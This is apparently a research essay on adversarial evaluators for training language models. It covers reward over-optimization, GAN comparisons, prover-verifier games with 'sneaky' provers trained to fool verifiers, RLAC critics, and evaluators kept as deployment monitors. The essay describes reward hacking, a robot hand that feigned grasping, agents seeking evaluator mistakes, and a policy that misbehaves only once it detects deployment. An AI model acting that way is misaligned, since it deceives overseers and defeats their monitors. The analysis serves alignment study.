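where K is the KL divergence allowed. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and the evaluator knows nothing about answers outside the comparisons. So, ignoring constants, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion, provided that K also grows.

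The model unrealistically assumes that a comparison gives no information about other answers. But the same square-root-of-logarithm growth also closely fit the results of experiments that trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The theorem also assumes that researchers choose comparisons without knowing anything about the answers' quality. An oversight league relies on the agent to supply more informative examples than researchers would choose this way, and these results don't rule out that the agent can do so.

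### What the corrections converge to

Adversarial training often cycles instead of converging, as some image generators and RARO's policy did. Gradient penalties and stored samples prevent much of this cycling, but the convergence proofs apply only near a solution.

Critics of such schemes warn that even if training is stable, a model that learns to judge outputs and a model that learns to score well with it can drift together towards outputs that no person would call good. In over-optimization, which critics often cite as an example, the reward model is frozen and only the policy changes, so there is no joint drift. Mode collapse is also mostly a separate problem. In a GAN, the real examples limit joint drift because the discriminator can exploit any difference it can detect between them and the generator's outputs.

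The limit depends on how good the discriminator is, and PARED's discriminator failed to detect that the policy was moving away from the reference answers. Defenders of oversight leagues are probably right that the agent and the evaluator gain nothing by colluding, since their goals are opposed, but drift can happen without collusion. It requires only that the evaluator fails to detect some errors and that training moves the agent toward making them.

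Another objection is that many evaluators fit the same initial examples, and nothing in the scheme selects the one people want. The proof that a GAN has a single solution doesn't rule this out, because it assumes unlimited real examples. Suppose people supply 1,000 examples of honest financial advice, all about household budgets. An evaluator that rewards honest advice fits them, and so does one that rewards any advice about household budgets. If the agent then gives honest advice about company accounts, the league labels it as bad, which favours the wrong evaluator.

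GANs start from random noise and get close to distributions that nobody could specify by hand, such as photographs of faces. This suggests that pressure from an adversary can lead a model towards a target that is hard to define. But the generated images still contain artefacts. The relevant comparison is with models that learn from the good examples alone, and the results of that comparison are mixed. BigGAN-deep made better pictures than the likelihood-trained VQ-VAE-2 but seems to have covered less of the variety in real images. An evaluator of human values would need good coverage, because its judgment matters most in unusual situations.

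One proposed repair is to let the evaluator ask people for new good examples when it is unsure. That would narrow the range of evaluators that fit the examples, but it still depends on people's judgments, which can be wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that labellers may choose an answer that only appears to match what they want. In one case, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More rounds with the same labellers would not remove such an error. Experiments with gold models can't measure it, because they define the gold model's score as the truth.

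### Whether a good evaluator is enough to produce good outputs

Even a very good evaluator may not contain enough information to generate good behaviour. For example, a model that reliably recognises good essays might have learned only the boundary between good and bad essays, and not what essays are like, so it couldn't write one. When people searched for the images that an image classifier scored highest for a given object, they got bizarre distortions of the object rather than realistic pictures.

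Someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for a model that writes typical ones. They need a reliable way to tell which essay is best. Image generators succeed partly because they don't search for the most face-like picture possible, so their success is little evidence that such a search is safe when a task demands an exceptional result.

The original argument is right about a GAN's discriminator, whose ideal scores are consistent with infinitely many target distributions. But an evaluator that recognises the correct product of two numbers does contain the answer, since a program could try every number until one passed. It doesn't provide an efficient way to search. Most evaluators of language models are somewhere between these cases, and they depend on a policy that already writes sensible answers.

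The usual training objective for a policy combines the two sources of information. It rewards a high score R and subtracts a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the initial policy π₀. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

If λ is 1 and R is the ideal discriminator's logit between the target and the initial policy, this is the formula Che and colleagues used to recover the target distribution. The evaluator corrects the initial policy, which supplies the knowledge of what answers are like.

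Developers often choose a much weaker penalty. Wolf and colleagues set λ to 0.0001. If one answer scored 0.001 higher than another, the optimal policy under that penalty would make the ratio of their probabilities about 22,000 times larger than it was under the initial policy. Training stops long before reaching this optimum, but it moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers rather than towards any distribution that people produced. Gao and colleagues found that varying the penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, so in their experiments the penalty worked like stopping early.

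### Agents that aim for a high score

Another objection to relying on evaluators is that a trained agent that wants a high evaluation has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates. Similarly, a child who cares about his mother's opinion of how hard he works could get what he wants by fooling her, while a child who cares about working hard could not. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so some of them will almost certainly exploit a mistake by the evaluator. Those who make this argument conclude that developers should build agents that value the outcome itself.

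Several replies cast doubt on how much this would help:

- Training can also instil the wrong value. If a trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards it, the agent may come to value pictures of diamonds, and it will pursue them just as hard.
- An evaluator doesn't have to be right about every possible plan. It has to be right about the plans that the agent can actually find.
- People with ordinary values still talk themselves into cults and harmful ideologies, so valuing the right things doesn't stop an agent from being misled by its own ideas.

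Defenders of the argument answer that a sensible agent considers only a few plans and has good reason to avoid fooling itself, whereas an agent that wants a high evaluation has reason to seek out the evaluator's mistakes. This difference seems real, but safety then depends on how the agent comes up with those few plans, which is again a result of its training.

The argument is about how an agent makes decisions, so it doesn't directly count against using evaluators in training. A policy can learn from an evaluator's score without coming to want a high score, just as a child can learn to value hard work from a parent's praise. Over-optimization can also happen without any motive to fool the evaluator. Best-of-n sampling never changes the policy's weights, yet Gao and colleagues found that the true score fell when n was large enough. So giving the agent better goals wouldn't solve the problem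 of selecting outputs with an imperfect evaluator.

### Schemes with an outside check

Some adversarial schemes avoid labelling outputs by their origin. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a verifier to judge solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers. The solutions came from a larger model, the prover, which played two roles depending on its instructions. As a "helpful" prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned reward for incorrect ones that did. Training went in rounds:

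1. Train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the initial prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of each prover's solutions are correct.
2. Train a fresh prover in both roles against that verifier.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture and start again.

A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, so the label doesn't depend on which prover wrote it. The ideal verifier therefore keeps distinguishing correct from incorrect solutions, whereas a GAN's ideal discriminator ends up giving everything the same score. Kirchner and colleagues proved this for a game in which the provers have unlimited capacity and the verifier commits to its scores first. At an equilibrium, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and accepted, and no prover can get an incorrect solution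 accepted.

The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues attacked each one with new provers trained only to deceive it, using three different reward functions. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 updates when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth remained exploitable by two of the three attacks until round 4. Most of the language-model judges were not tested this way, with fresh policies trained against the finished evaluator. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are far from a complete set.

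Verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and very small ones made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings. Either way, the result fits poorly with the idea of keeping an evaluator "ahead" of an agent, which assumes that their abilities lie on a single scale. But an agent could never fool an evaluator that rejected all of its outputs, even though that evaluator would be useless in general.

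Correct labels didn't guarantee that the verifier learned to judge correctness. One version of the reward gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution suited its role and a fixed low reward otherwise. With this reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer updates in round 3 than in round 1. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could separate them without checking the mathematics. A reward that put being convincing first gave better results, probably because it kept the two styles closer together. VARL's discriminator similarly learned the size of a bug fix instead of whether it worked.

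The training also made solutions easier for people to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to be correct, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and stayed as easy to judge as the initial model's, but it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness. In later rounds, contractors got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

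*RLAC* (2025) applies an outside check to tasks where nobody can list every requirement in advance. For example, a generator writes a short biography, a critic names one claim that is probably false, and a validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the generator 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed, so the critic earns nothing for a false accusation.

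With an 8-billion-parameter generator writing eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training on a frozen reward model reached only 72.3%. Two further experiments, on a 4-billion-parameter generator, changed the validator or the critic:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
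|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic keeps training, validator answers at random | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic, real validator | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic keeps training, real validator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

When the validator answered at random, the critic and the generator kept training against each other but achieved nothing. Freezing the critic hurt performance much less. It even slightly raised the share of correct facts, though partly because the generator stated fewer facts. So on this task, a reliable outside check mattered far more than co-training the evaluator.

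Keeping the critic in training still had advantages. By the end, the frozen critic had become much worse at finding real errors. About 81% of the claims it challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the critic that kept training. In a similar test on programming, the share of test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds for a frozen critic, but stayed above 39% for the co-trained one. The final programs were only slightly better with the co-trained critic, as 93.3% passed a standard benchmark, compared with 92.1% with the frozen one.

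A scheme that relies on a validator can cover only what the validator can check. The validator in *RLAC* can check whether a stated fact is true, but not whether a biography leaves out something important. No validator exists for many questions about what people want, which is why researchers proposed oversight leagues.

### Where the comparison with GANs breaks down

An image GAN has a large supply of real photographs, but nobody can supply examples of the desired behaviour for tasks beyond human ability. If the examples come from people and the agent writes a correct proof that no person could have written, the ideal discriminator scores it 0, because such proofs never appear among the human examples. Matching the target distribution would then prevent the agent from exceeding human ability. A verifier that judges correctness doesn't have this problem, but Kirchner and colleagues trained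 their verifiers on problems with known answers and left problems without them to later work.

GAN developers usually discard the discriminator after training, but an alignment scheme may need to keep its evaluator to monitor a deployed system. By the end of training, the evaluator's scores may be nearly constant, or it may no longer detect the agent's early failures. Once deployed, it is also frozen unless somebody keeps updating it, and it may have to evaluate systems it never trained against. A deployed agent could do serious harm before its evaluator is corrected, whereas a GAN generator that fools its discriminator for 500 updates wastes only some training time, and later updates can correct the error.

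A generator has no information about whether its next picture will go to the discriminator or to a user, so its samples come from the same distribution in both cases. A language model's behaviour, however, depends on its context. In the mathematics experiments, a prover with the same weights wrote honest or deceptive solutions depending on one instruction. Its developers trained it to do this, so the result isn't evidence that models do so on their own. But if a policy could tell training from deployment and behaved badly only in deployment, the evaluator would never be trained on examples of that bad behaviour.

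Gao and colleagues didn't expect that their models could deliberately manipulate an evaluator, and they caution that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can. Developers could collect a policy's outputs after deployment and add them to the evaluator's training data. This would be easy in a scheme that labels outputs by origin, but the evaluator would learn to reject the policy's good behaviour along with the bad. Separating the two would again require a person or a validator to judge the outputs.
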